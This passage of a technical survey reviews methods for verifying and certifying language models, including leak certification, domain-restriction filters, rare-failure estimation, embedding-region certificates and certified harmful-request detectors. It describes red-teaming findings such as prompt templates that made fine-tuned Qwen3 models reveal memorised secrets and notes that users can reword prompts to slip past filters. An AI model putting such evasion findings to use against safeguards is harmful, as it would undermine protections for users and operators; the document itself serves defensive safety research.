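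In one experiment, the system had to find a smaller program equivalent to a given one and prove the equivalence. It succeeded for 15 of 18 benchmark languages within 300 seconds, with verification taking between 10 and 91 seconds. In another, it had to learn from examples a program that provably satisfied a partial specification, and it succeeded for 11 of the 18.

A random search found these programs by making small changes to candidate programs and testing them on 1,000 labelled strings. None came from a neural network, so they have no parameter count to compare with GPT-2's, and the proofs don't apply to any trained transformer. To apply a proof to a trained model, someone would have to show that the model computes the same function as the program.

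*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the transformer instead and converts it into a weighted automaton. A weighted automaton has a finite number of states and attaches a number to each move between them, and standard algorithms exist for comparing and checking such machines. The conversion builds a table in which each row is a possible beginning of a text, each column is a possible ending, and each entry is the model's output on the two joined together. If the table has rank r, meaning that r rows are enough to generate all the others by weighted sums, an automaton with r states reproduces the model exactly on the texts covered. An automaton with fewer states can only approximate it.

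The difficulty is the size of the table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2.5 billion beginnings of at most two tokens and equally many endings, so the table has about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Agarwal and colleagues regard this exponential growth in size as a consequence of how much transformers can express. The conversion also covers only a simplified transformer with one attention layer, and they haven't applied it to a real model.

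### Can any input produce a given output?

A general verifier would have to determine, for any transformer, whether some input produces a given output. The answer depends heavily on what we assume about the input's length and the precision of the arithmetic.

If texts can be any length and the model's arithmetic is precise enough, no algorithm can decide for every transformer whether it accepts at least one text. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves this for models with only two softmax attention layers and no information about word order. Such a model can count tokens and test whether the counts satisfy a polynomial equation. For example, it could accept a text with x copies of "a" and y copies of "b" exactly when x² = 2y² + 1, as with three copies of "a" and two of "b". The model then accepts some text exactly when the equation has a solution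 in whole numbers, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for all polynomial equations.

The construction needs more precision as the text gets longer. Attention computes averages, so one extra "a" makes less difference in a longer text, and a model with a fixed number of bits per value eventually can't detect it. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) had already proved undecidability for a different design, in which each position attends only to the tokens with the highest score and the model receives detailed numerical information about positions. That result holds even if the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the length of the text.

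Fixed precision makes the question decidable but still very hard. In the general case that Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange studied, any algorithm needs at least exponential time for some models. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) considers transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other position. These models can enforce a count up to 2^(2^N), which is about 10³⁰⁸ for N = 10, while their size grows only polynomially with N. The shortest input that such a model accepts can therefore be extremely long, and under standard assumptions no algorithm can decide the question in less than double exponential time. Checking whether two such transformers accept the same texts is equally hard.

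A deployed chatbot has fixed precision and a maximum input length, so in principle one could always decide the question for it by trying every input. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ sequences of 1,000 tokens. If the maximum length is part of the problem and isn't exponentially large, the question is NP-complete for the design with highest-score attention. A suitable input is easy to check once found, but there is no known fast way to find one in general.

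A safety certificate must show that no bad input exists. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) studied whether any prompt of limited length makes a model reveal a secret. They assume that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt and that a program can recognise a leak. Under these assumptions, certifying that there is no leak is co-NP-complete. Unless NP = co-NP, which most theorists doubt, some safe models have no short proof of safety that a computer could check quickly. Certification is harder still if the model samples its answers randomly and the chance of a leak must stay below a threshold such as 10%.

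These results describe the worst case over a whole class of models. A particular model can still have a short proof, like those Gross and colleagues found, and classes with a helpful structure may be easier. Feng and Stiller identify one such class, in which the early layers let each position see only a short window of neighbouring tokens, and a single attention head then averages over the whole text to choose between two outputs. For these models, an efficient algorithm can find the worst prompt exactly. Clearing the denominator again gives a sum in which each term depends on one window, so the algorithm can move along the text and keep track of only the last few tokens.

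Two layers that each attend to the whole text are enough to make the problem co-NP-complete again, even with one head per layer. The second layer's input at each position then depends on choices made throughout the prompt, so the algorithm can no longer treat the windows separately. Current language models have dozens of such layers.

### Limiting an answer whatever the prompt

Feng and Stiller also mention a way to avoid the analysis. If a trusted filter checks every output and replaces any leak with a harmless message, no prompt can produce a leak, however complicated the model is. This works for a secret that a program can recognise. It is harder to keep a medical chatbot from helping with tax fraud this way, because no program can list all the answers that count as off-topic.

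Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use a second language model for the comparison. This guide model, G, learns only from texts on the permitted topic and never reads the user's prompt. For their experiment on Shakespeare's plays, the main model L was a version of Gemma 2 with about 2 billion parameters, and the guide had 33.7 million. When a prompt x arrives, the system, which they call VALID, works as follows:

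1. L writes an answer y with N tokens.
2. The system computes L(y|x), the probability that L gives this answer to this prompt, and G(y), the probability that the guide writes the same text unprompted.
3. If L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), the system returns the answer. The number k sets how strict the test is.
4. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times in total, and then declines to answer.

The guarantee follows in a few lines. On each attempt, the system returns a particular answer y only if L writes it and the test passes. If the test fails for y, the chance of returning it is zero. If the test passes, the chance is L(y|x), which the test itself limits to 2^(kN) · G(y). With at most T attempts, the whole system M satisfies

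M(y|x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

The right-hand side doesn't contain the prompt. An attacker may find a prompt that makes L almost certain to write y, but then L(y|x) is too large and the system rejects the answer. The proof requires no analysis of either model's layers, so it works for models of any size. Like a smoothing certificate, the guarantee covers only the combined system, not L alone.

Suppose L gives each token of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the answer is on topic and 0.01 if it isn't. The ratio of L's probability to the guide's is then 2 per token for an on-topic answer and 10 for an off-topic one. A threshold of k = 1.5 allows a ratio of about 2.8 per token, so the on-topic answer passes and the off-topic answer fails. With T = 1, the probability of producing the off-topic answer is at most 2¹⁵ · 0.01¹⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, for any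 prompt.

However, the system may refuse good answers, particularly confident ones. Given a precise question, a good model may assign each token of the right answer a probability of 0.9. The guide, which isn't given the prompt, may assign each token only 0.05. The ratio is then 18, and the system refuses. Retrying doesn't help if the model keeps giving the same answer. To accept it, k would have to be about 4.2, which raises the limit on the off-topic answer to about 4 × 10⁻⁸. Above k = 6.6, the limit would exceed 1 and guarantee nothing. Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions and describe the effect on refusals as minimal, but raising k to accept more confident answers always weakens the guarantee.

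The certificate also limits one exact answer at a time, and a harmful answer can have a vast number of paraphrases. Adding up the limits for all forbidden answers of length N gives

T · 2^(kN) · (the guide's total probability of writing a forbidden answer of that length).

For k = 1.5 and 100 tokens, the factor 2^(kN) is about 10⁴⁵. The combined limit is therefore useful only if the guide has almost no chance of writing anything forbidden, and nobody can list all the forbidden answers to check this. For this reason, Emde and colleagues certify a finite set of forbidden answers.

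Even then, the number of forbidden answers in the collection matters. One proposed limit is a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per request, for a service that handles 10 requests per second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. The service handles about 315 million requests a year, so any single forbidden answer would appear at most about 0.3 times a year on average. But if the collection contains 1,000 answers and each may appear with probability 10⁻⁹, the certificate allows an average of up to 315 forbidden answers a year.

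### Sampling from a distribution of prompts

A statistical certificate can cover a category of failure, such as biased answers, without listing each one. It requires a stated distribution of prompts, for instance questions about job applicants with randomly chosen names and opening phrases. An evaluator draws prompts from it independently, judges the model's answers, and calculates a confidence interval for the failure rate. The method doesn't require access to the model's weights, and the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the model's size.

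If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

With no failures in 3,000 samples, the limit on the failure rate is therefore about 0.1%. A single failure would raise it to about 0.16%. A rate of 0.1% would still allow a million failures in a billion uses. Reducing the limit to one in a billion would take about 3 billion samples without a failure. Whoever judges the answers must also be reliable enough not to miss any failures.

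Feng and Stiller's experiments show how much a clean sample can miss. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, to memorize invented 16-character secrets and refuse to reveal them. They wrote eight options for each of four parts of a request, such as the user's claimed role and the answer's format. This gave 4,096 prompts per secret, few enough to try them all. In 30 of 48 pairings of a secret and a trained model, the model leaked the secret on at least one prompt.

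A random sample of 256 prompts would have missed every leak in 41% of those 30 cases. In 13 of them, at most seven of the 4,096 prompts caused a leak. If only one prompt causes a leak, an auditor would have to try 3,892 prompts to have a 95% chance of finding it. This is consistent with the usual confidence limit, which allows for up to 46 leaking prompts after 256 clean results.

Trying every prompt in the set removes statistical uncertainty, but the result still depends on how the software runs the model. One combination leaked the secret on a single prompt when the software processed prompts in groups of eight, and on none when it processed them one at a time. The one-at-a-time check covered all 4,096 prompts and correctly found no leak, but a separate search extracted the secret from the same combination using differently worded prompts.

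### Estimating failures too rare to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) looks for ways to estimate failure rates far too low for ordinary sampling to detect. It draws prompts from a stated distribution, has the model always pick its most likely next token, and estimates how often the model picks one particular token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies the same problem for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

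One approach, importance sampling, searches for prompts that produce the token and then corrects for having searched. Suppose a prompt has a probability of 10⁻⁸ under the stated distribution, but the search picks it half the time. Each time it appears, the method gives it a weight of 10⁻⁸/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁸, so on average it contributes the correct 10⁻⁸. In Wu and Hilton's comparisons across eight kinds of input, the best importance-sampling method had less than half the average error of a constant guess. But if the search finds no prompt that produces the token, the estimate is zero, which often happens for the rarest tokens.

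Another of their methods collects the model's final internal vector for each of a set of ordinary prompts and splits it into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder. With 10,000 prompts, this produces 100 million combined vectors, some of which may produce the token even if none of the original vectors did. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which is not quite true in real models, and it tends to overestimate the probability of rare tokens.

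Parulekar and Liu break a rare event into a series of more common ones. Their method starts with a population of internal vectors, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes altered copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth of the vectors pass each of six stages, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and each stage requires only a modest number of vectors. The altered copies come from a fitted approximation of the model's usual internal states, so the accuracy of that approximation limits the accuracy of the estimate.

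This had less bias than recombining vectors on models with one and four layers, and the results were nearly equal on a two-layer model. The ranking can reverse if underestimating a risk is considered much worse than overestimating it, because the older method errs on the cautious side. None of these methods produces a certificate, because their estimates have no proven limit on the error. The estimates are also for a single output token and for models far smaller than a chatbot.

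### Why an attacker falls outside a distribution

Even an exact failure rate would not limit an attacker, because it describes prompts drawn at random and an attacker can choose the prompt. A prompt that makes up a billionth of the distribution hardly affects the failure rate, but someone who knows it can make the model fail every time and can share it with others. Adding known attacks to the distribution gives information about attacks of the same kind, but an attacker can invent a new kind.

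Importance sampling searches for a prompt that triggers the rare output, which is the same search an attacker would carry out. It then multiplies the result by a tiny weight because ordinary users would almost never type that prompt, but an attacker has no reason to apply that weight.

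## Does a certified embedding region contain any other text?

A ball around a prompt's token embeddings contains infinitely many vectors, but someone who can submit only text can reach very few of them. For each token wᵢ in the prompt, let m(wᵢ) be the distance from its embedding to the nearest other embedding in the model's lookup table. If every vector may move by up to ε, the region contains a second text exactly when

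ε ≥ m(wᵢ) for at least one position i.

At any smaller radius, the only text in the region is the prompt at its centre. Running the model once on that prompt would show its label, so the certificate adds no information about how the model labels text.

This emptiness argument applies to balls whose radius depends on what a verifier can prove, not on where other tokens lie. It doesn't apply to the boxes that Jia and colleagues drew around lists of substitutes, because those boxes contain other texts by construction.

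### Distances between tokens in BERT-tiny

Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from each of BERT-tiny's 30,522 token embeddings to its nearest neighbour. They used the ℓ∞ norm, so the distance between two embeddings is the largest difference in any of their 128 coordinates.

| Tokens | Distance to the nearest other token |
|---|---|
| Closest pair | 0.030 |
| 10% of tokens | at most 0.072 |
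| 25% | at most 0.093 |
| 50% | at most 0.106 |
| 75% | at most 0.119 |
| 90% | at most 0.134 |

The main certificates for this model have radii of 0.001 to 0.002. The two closest tokens are 15 times the larger radius apart, and a typical token is 53 times that radius from its nearest neighbour, so none of these balls contains a second text. When the method certified the labels of 95 out of 100 film reviews at a radius of 0.002, it therefore covered only those 95 texts.

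A long prompt is more likely to include a token with a close neighbour. For ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, a region of radius 0.072 would contain at least one other text about 65% of the time. But a region with one extra text is hardly more useful than one with only the original, since running the model twice would check both texts. A proof starts to save work when many positions have neighbours within the radius. If ten positions have one each, the region contains 1,024 texts.

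### Uses for a region with only one text in it

Zhang and colleagues reply that they target continuous perturbations, not word substitutions. They give two examples: prompt tuning, in which developers train a few extra vectors and put them in front of the text, and gradient-based attacks on embeddings. Both feed a model vectors that match no token's embedding. But prompt tuning doesn't require the trained vectors to stay within 0.002 of a token's embedding, and an attacker who can feed vectors into an open model has no reason to stay that close either.

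A ball also covers small changes to the lookup table itself. If software rounds the stored embeddings and no number changes by more than ε, the model receives only vectors from inside the ball, and the certificate still holds for that prompt. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* that if a small change to the embedding weights makes a model fail, some change to its input must make it fail too. In their experiments on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, random changes to all the weights did no harm up to a certain size, but even a small step in the worst direction, which a certificate has to cover, destroyed every ability they tested.

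The remaining use is to test claims about what an attention head does, and the results depend on the choice of region. For the two heads in BERT-tiny's first layer, Zhang and colleagues could always certify the top token inside a ball of radius 0.002, but much less often inside the region built from five paraphrases. In two other tests, they checked whether chosen tokens keep at least a fifth of the attention and put limits on the entropy of the attention weights, which measures how evenly a head spreads its attention. The table gives the range over three sets of paraphrases.

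| Test | Ball, both heads | Paraphrases, first head | Paraphrases, second head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen tokens keep a fifth of attention | always certified | 71% | 14–71% |
| Width of the certified entropy range (nats) | close to 0 | about 0.68 | 0.88–1.41 |

The ball could not tell the heads apart, and the paraphrase region could. However, the difference may not appear on real sentences, because the region extends well beyond the paraphrases. At each token position it consists of the points

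x̄ + α₁(x₁ − x̄) + … + α₅(x₅ − x̄), with every αᵢ between −1 and 1,

where x₁ to x₅ are the paraphrases' vectors and x̄ is their average. Suppose that the five vectors have the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some coordinate. The average is 2, and the region runs from −4 to 8, three times as wide as it needs to be. A head may fail a test because of a vector that is far from all five sentences. Running the model on the five paraphrases would show directly whether the head's favourite token changes among them. The region could add information about other sentences, but Zhang and colleagues did not look for any inside it and treat discrete tokens as outside the paper's scope.

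### Distances in larger models

Zhang and colleagues also certified two GPT-2 models, but report token distances only for BERT-tiny. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) provides some indirect evidence for GPT-2 by counting how many tokens lie within each distance of a given token. For "¢", the pattern of the counts changes at a distance of about 3.9. If this is a straight-line distance, a token that far away must differ from "¢" by at least about 0.14 (3.9/√768) in at least one of its 768 coordinates. That is 70 times the largest radius in the next-token tests on GPT-2. But other tokens may lie closer to "¢" than 3.9, so this doesn't prove that the certified balls contain no other tokens.

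In a larger model, whether a certified region contains other text would depend on the ratio of the certified radius to the distance between tokens, not on the distance alone. Suppose a model begins by multiplying its embeddings by a matrix of weights. If someone multiplied every embedding by ten and divided every weight in that matrix by ten, the model would give the same answers, but the distances between tokens and the radii that a verifier could certify would all be ten times as large. For BERT-tiny at a radius of 0.002, the ratio is 7% for the closest pair of tokens and 2% for a typical token.

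Other models may well have different ratios. A larger vocabulary puts more tokens in the same space, which tends to bring neighbours closer. More coordinates tend to increase ℓ∞ distances, because the ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. The certified radius also depends on how loose the verifier's bounds are, and they generally get looser as models grow. The BERT-tiny results show that certification can succeed on nearly every input while the certified regions contain no other text, but they don't establish how often this happens in a model a thousand times its size.

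### What a token's neighbourhood looks like

A small ball is a natural region in a space where a short step in any direction leads to a similar object. Many theories of neural networks assume something like this for text, namely that the data lie near a manifold, which is a smooth surface with the same number of dimensions everywhere. Robinson and colleagues tested whether token embeddings fit this description.

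Their test counts the points within distance r of a token. On a smooth surface with d dimensions, the count grows in proportion to rᵈ. On a flat sheet, for example, doubling r multiplies the count by four. A plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r is therefore a straight line with slope d. A statistically significant change in the slope is evidence against a smooth surface near that token.

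They also tested a weaker assumption, called a fibre bundle, under which the slope may fall as the distance grows but may not rise. A rope behaves like this, since it has three dimensions close up and looks like a line from far away.

The table shows how many tokens failed each test in four open models. The last column gives the estimated number of dimensions at short distances for the middle half of each model's tokens.

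| Model | Tokens | Failed the smooth-surface test | Failed the weaker test | Estimated dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 at short distances, 7 at longer ones | 20 to 531 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 and 1 | 4,096 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 and 2 | 9 to 220 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 and 0 | 2 to 235 |

About one token in a thousand failed the first test. A token failed if its p-value was below 0.001, so without correction for multiple testing, about 50 tokens would fail by chance in each of GPT-2 and Pythia, and about 32 in each of the other two models. The actual counts are not much higher. Robinson and colleagues say their reported p-values account for multiple testing, and this part of the evidence depends heavily on that correction. A token could also fail because the surface is smooth but sharply curved, and passing doesn't show that the surface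 is smooth.

The varying dimensions are separate evidence against a single smooth surface, which would have the same dimension everywhere. Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B have identical vocabularies, so the large difference between them must come from something other than the choice of tokens, most likely training. This is another reason not to apply BERT-tiny's distances to other models.

A certificate remains sound however the tokens are arranged, because the proof covers every vector in the ball. But the same radius can mean very different things for different tokens. Earlier work that Robinson and colleagues cite found isolated tokens in most models, whose surroundings have an estimated dimension of zero. The token "#" in GPT-2, by contrast, has an estimated dimension of about 53. If that estimate held at all distances, a ball just large enough to contain one other token would have to grow by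 only about 23% to contain the entire vocabulary. Very few radii would therefore give a ball that contained a handful of alternatives to "#" and little else.

Some of the irregular tokens, such as "affect", "monitor" and "wins", have more than one meaning or grammatical role. Robinson and colleagues predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will get less stable answers. They prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities in the embeddings carry through to a model's output, but leave experiments on answers to future work.

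### Building regions from paraphrases

With sentence embeddings, a region can start from texts that have the same meaning. The SafeNLP benchmark takes this approach, with a small classifier that labels vectors from a separate language model, the encoder. *NLP Verification* uses the term "embedding gap" to mean that some vectors don't correspond to any sentence. The paper also uses it more broadly for any mismatch that the encoder introduces, such as placing sentences with different meanings close together.

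The experiments used two sets of sentences. One contains 3,400 ways of asking whether the user is talking to a machine, such as "Are you a robot?", and 3,400 other sentences. The other contains 1,417 medical questions and 1,500 non-medical ones. The classifier had to recognise the robot questions in the first set, so that a chatbot could disclose what it is, and the medical questions in the second, so that a chatbot could avoid giving medical advice.

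To build a region, a program makes several altered versions of a sentence by adding typos, by deleting, repeating or reordering words, or by rewriting the whole sentence. It then rotates the coordinates to line up with the directions in which the resulting vectors vary most, and draws a box around the vectors. The rotation makes the box tighter.

The paper compares the verifiability and generalisability of these boxes with those of cubes that extend a distance ε from a sentence in every coordinate. Verifiability is the share of regions in which a verifier can prove that the label never changes. Generalisability is the share of altered test sentences whose vectors fall inside at least one region, whether or not the verifier succeeded there. The test set had 144,500 altered robot questions and 11,209 altered medical questions. The table gives percentages for a classifier with ordinary training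 and the ERAN verifier.

| Regions | Robot questions: sentences inside | Robot questions: regions proved | Medical: sentences inside | Medical: regions proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 1.95 | 88.67 | 0.09 | 97.86 |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 38.47 | 0.00 | 28.49 | 5.00 |
| Boxes around altered versions | 47.67 | 1.80 | 28.74 | 50.09 |
| One box for the whole class | 50.91 | 0.00 | 37.13 | 0.00 |

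The small cubes have the same weakness as the balls in BERT-tiny. The verifier certified nearly all of the 989 cubes around medical questions, but only ten of the 11,209 altered questions fell inside any of them. Cubes ten times as wide contained more than a quarter of the altered questions, but the verifier could certify very few of these wider cubes.

Boxes around altered sentences improve this trade-off, most clearly for medical questions. They contain about as many sentences as the larger cubes, and the verifier proved ten times as many of these boxes as of the cubes. The 3,400 boxes around robot questions fill about 6 × 10⁻²³ per cent of the smallest box around the whole training set, yet nearly half of the altered questions lie inside them. A region's volume is therefore a poor guide to how much text it contains.

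Many of the unproved boxes were safe. Marabou, a slower verifier that is complete for this kind of network, proved 11.69% of the boxes around robot questions and 61.57% of those around medical questions. After the team trained classifiers on the worst points in such boxes, the figures rose to 45.12% and 82.24%. With the retrained classifier, the share of medical boxes proved ranged from 29.10% to 88.41% across four verifiers.

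### How new the sentences inside are

The paper describes the sentences in its test set as unseen, but they come from the same original questions as the boxes, and mostly from the same kinds of alteration. The percentages therefore measure how well the boxes cover typing errors and rearrangements of known questions, not how many independently worded questions would fall inside.

A later experiment in the paper has a more serious problem because its results closely follow the share of boxes that Marabou proved. The experiment added rewrites by a chatbot called Vicuna and counted only sentences inside proved boxes. In the best case, those boxes contained 21.65% of the altered robot questions and 70.6% of the altered medical questions, and Marabou had proved 21.89% of the robot boxes and 73.47% of the medical boxes. The same happens with larger encoders. In one case, Marabou proved 20.19% of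 the medical boxes, and they contained 20.17% of the sentences.

This would be expected if the program had drawn the boxes around the test sentences themselves. Each box would then contain the sentences used to draw it, so proving a fifth of the boxes would cover about a fifth of the sentences. The paper describes generating the boxes and the test sentences from the same originals with the same set of alterations, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the 70.6% measures the verifier's success a second time and is not evidence about new questions.

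### Sentences of the wrong class

A region can also contain sentences that don't belong in it. If the encoder places an insult inside a box of robot questions, a proof for that box guarantees that the classifier will label the insult as a robot question. *NLP Verification* defines the embedding error as the share of regions that contain at least one sentence of the wrong class.

At worst, only three of 3,400 boxes (0.09%) contained a test sentence from the other class, and no medical box contained a non-medical one. When sentences from the other class were altered, at most 101 of 40,270 fell inside a proved box. One was "You a chump", altered from "Are you a chump?". However, the test sentences came from a fixed collection, and the team did not search for sentences that the encoder would misplace.

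The embedding error counts only sentences that started out in the other class, so it also leaves out rewrites with the wrong label, even though the boxes contain them by construction. Two people checked 50 of Vicuna's rewrites from each dataset. For robot questions, one judged that 20% no longer had the right label, and the other said 24%. If a fifth of the rewrites were wrong and the mistakes were independent, about two-thirds of the boxes built from five rewrites would contain at least one wrong rewrite. This estimate is rough because the two people often disagreed about which rewrites were wrong. The team also tried discarding rewrites whose vectors were too far from the original's, which removed a third of the robot rewrites and may have removed some of the mistakes.

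### What the proof covers

The proof covers only the small classifier, not the encoders, which have between 22 million and 2.7 billion parameters. A larger encoder doesn't necessarily help. With the two larger encoders, the boxes had at least 10⁵² times the volume, and Marabou verified 20% to 25% of the medical boxes, compared with 71% for the smallest encoder.

A version of the emptiness argument applies again when the proof leaves out the encoder. When a user types a new question, the encoder produces a vector, and a program can check whether it lies in a proved box. If it does, the certificate guarantees the label, but running the classifier on the vector would have given the same label with very little computation. The proof would be useful in advance if developers knew which questions the encoder would place in the box, but they have no guarantee for questions they haven't tried. Someone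 who wants to avoid the filter can reword a question until its vector falls outside every box.

Training on the boxes did help the whole system in ordinary tests, and these gains don't depend on the certificate. With the smallest encoder, the classifier recognised 94.7% of altered robot questions, up from 71.9%. But it also raised more false alarms, and the share of its "robot question" labels that were correct fell from 94.8% to 81.3%.

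### SafeNLP in the 2026 competition

In 2024, the team turned its method into SafeNLP, the first language benchmark in VNN-COMP, which was still in use in 2026. Ladner and colleagues list 13 verifiers in the 2026 contest. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, entered every benchmark, and ACT, which came tenth, attempted 14, including SafeNLP.

A verifier can score high on SafeNLP even if the classifiers are not robust, because it earns as many points for finding a vector where the label changes as for proving that none exists. The organisers then scale the results so that the best verifier on each benchmark gets 100, even if it left many cases unsolved.

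Under the 2026 contest's stricter rules, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the stated region, and the organisers run the network on it to check the output. A SafeNLP input is a list of 30 numbers, and the rules don't require that it come from a sentence. A verifier can therefore earn full points for a failure that no user could cause by typing.

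## Does distance between prompts follow meaning?

Inserting one word turns "The tablets are safe for children" into "The tablets are not safe for children". "The doctor arrived late" and "Our physician wasn't on time" mean nearly the same thing but share no words.

The region within one word edit of the first sentence contains its opposite, so a certificate for that region guarantees that both get the same label. This is fine for a classifier that sorts texts by topic, but not for one that has to catch dangerous medical advice. A region that allows only substitutions excludes the sentence with "not" inserted, because the insertion changes the length. It still allows similar reversals, such as changing "now safe" to "not safe".

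Turning one sentence about the doctor into the other takes five word edits. A region of five edits around a four-word sentence contains every text of up to five words, including "Sell the car". When two texts have no words in common, the distance between them is the length of the longer one, so a region around one that includes the other also contains every text up to that length. No limit on the number of edits can therefore include this paraphrase and exclude unrelated sentences.

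### How many tokens carry a harmful meaning

Chen and colleagues estimated how far a region around a harmful request can extend before it includes harmless texts. Let K be the smallest number of tokens whose information an attacker has to remove to make the request harmless. Swapping a token for a synonym doesn't count, because it keeps the information. The correct verdict changes after those K removals, so it can stay the same only up to a radius of K − 1.

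They annotated K for 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and got an average limit of 2.12 tokens. They then compared this human limit with the certified radii of detectors built from four chat models. Each detector is a chat model instructed to label a request as safe or unsafe, and to choose "safe" if the request is unclear. For each request, the program made a million copies, hiding or replacing each token with 10% probability. A separate language model repaired each copy before the detector labelled it. Computing all the certificates took about two weeks on eight graphics processors.

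The table gives the average certified radius at 99% confidence per request. In the last row, the noise replaces single characters, so the radius is in characters.

| Noise | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Human limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens hidden | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| Tokens replaced | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.54 | 2.02 | 2.12 |
| Characters replaced | 2.25 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.84 | 4.04 |

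The GPT-4o detector comes close to the human limit, but the researchers estimated that limit from a single set of their own annotations, and it may be too high. The paper's example of K = 2 is a request that is harmful only if it includes both a harmful action and a target, but removing either one would make it harmless, so K is 1. In another example, the repairing model made a request for instructions to hack into a corporate network harmless by changing "hack" to "log". Since changing one word was enough, the human limit for this request is 0. Any detector with a certified radius of 1 for it would also have to flag a harmless question about logging in.

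The human limit applies to a detector only if the detector agrees with people about every text in the region. The masking bound from earlier shows why. Suppose the detector gives a score of 0 to every copy that hides all K critical tokens. Those copies have probability β^K, so p_A is at most 1 − β^K. After d changes, the guaranteed average is then at most

1 − β^K − (1 − β^d) = β^d − β^K,

which is positive only if d is less than K. The certified radius therefore can't exceed the human limit.

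The repairing model can break this assumption by guessing the missing words. In the question about logging in, the noise hides "log" in a tenth of the copies. At the threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, the smoothed detector flags the question if the repaired text looks harmful in as few as about one in 2,200 of those copies.

Something like this seems to have happened when Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to repair the copies for the Llama-3-8B detector. With hidden tokens, the average radius rose from 1.82 to 2.76, which is above the human limit. They explain that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful request from its context even after the critical words have changed. If the annotations are right, at least one certified region contains a harmless text that the detector is certain to flag, so part of what the larger radius guarantees is false alarms.

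### Longer requests and higher thresholds

Chen and colleagues repeated each request up to five times to see how length affects the radius. An attacker has to remove the harmful meaning from every copy, so K grows in proportion to the number of copies. The table shows the results for the Llama-3-8B detector. The last row gives the best average any detector could reach with 25% of tokens replaced if it never flagged a text without its critical tokens.

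| Noise or limit | Stated once | Twice | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of tokens hidden | 1.82 | 3.70 | 3.94 | 3.88 |
| 25% of tokens hidden | 1.44 | 4.20 | 5.90 | 6.84 |
| 10% of tokens replaced | 1.54 | 3.22 | 3.82 | 3.94 |
| 25% of tokens replaced | 1.06 | 3.26 | 5.34 | 6.62 |
| Human limit | 2.12 | 5.24 | 8.36 | 14.60 |
| Best possible with 25% replaced | 2.10 | 4.54 | 6.16 | 7.96 |

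The certified radii grow at first but then level off, and at five repetitions the best one is less than half the human limit. The threshold is a better explanation for this gap than the one the paper gives. It limits the masking radius to 4 at a rate of 10% and to 7 at 25%, however good the detector is, and the measured averages of 3.88 and 6.84 are just below these caps. The paper attributes the gap to noise becoming more likely to remove the harmful information as requests get longer, but its own formula implies the opposite. For K = 3 and β = 0.25, the chance of hiding every critical token falls from about 1.6% for a single request to about one in a billion for five copies.

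Repetition is also an unusual way to make a prompt longer. A long document with one harmful sentence has about the same K as that sentence alone, so its human limit doesn't grow with its length.

The radius shrinks quickly as the threshold rises. Averaged over three of the detectors with hidden tokens, it falls from 1.64 to 1.15 at a threshold of 0.001, 0.89 at 0.01, and zero at 0.1. The close match between 2.02 and 2.12 therefore depends on a very low threshold and doesn't show that the detector's boundary is the same as the annotators'.

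Another test covered text added to the end of a request. The program appended padding and applied noise to everything after the tenth token. For Llama-3-8B, the average radius was 6.57 with 25% of those tokens hidden, 12.35 with 50% and infinite with 100%. The radius is infinite at 100% because nothing after the tenth token can then affect the detector. But Chen and colleagues point out that "tell me how to make a bomb" may reasonably count as harmless if the user adds "Do not answer this", and a detector with an infinite radius would ignore that addition.

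### When the answer should change

Researchers call this error excessive invariance and first studied it in images. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested a network that reads handwritten digits. Its certificate guaranteed the right label for 87% of test images even if every pixel changed by up to 40% of the brightness range. The team looked for changes within this limit that turned one digit into another, and asked 40 people to label the results.

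On 100 images altered by a program, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but the region contains images of other digits, for which the guaranteed label is wrong.

Greater robustness made this error more common. In another test, the program changed about 26 pixels per image. When people read the changed image as a different digit, an ordinary network gave the same new label 80% of the time, while five networks built or trained for robustness did so 27% to 58% of the time. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this error, because the test set contains tidy, centred digits and few, if any, such borderline cases.

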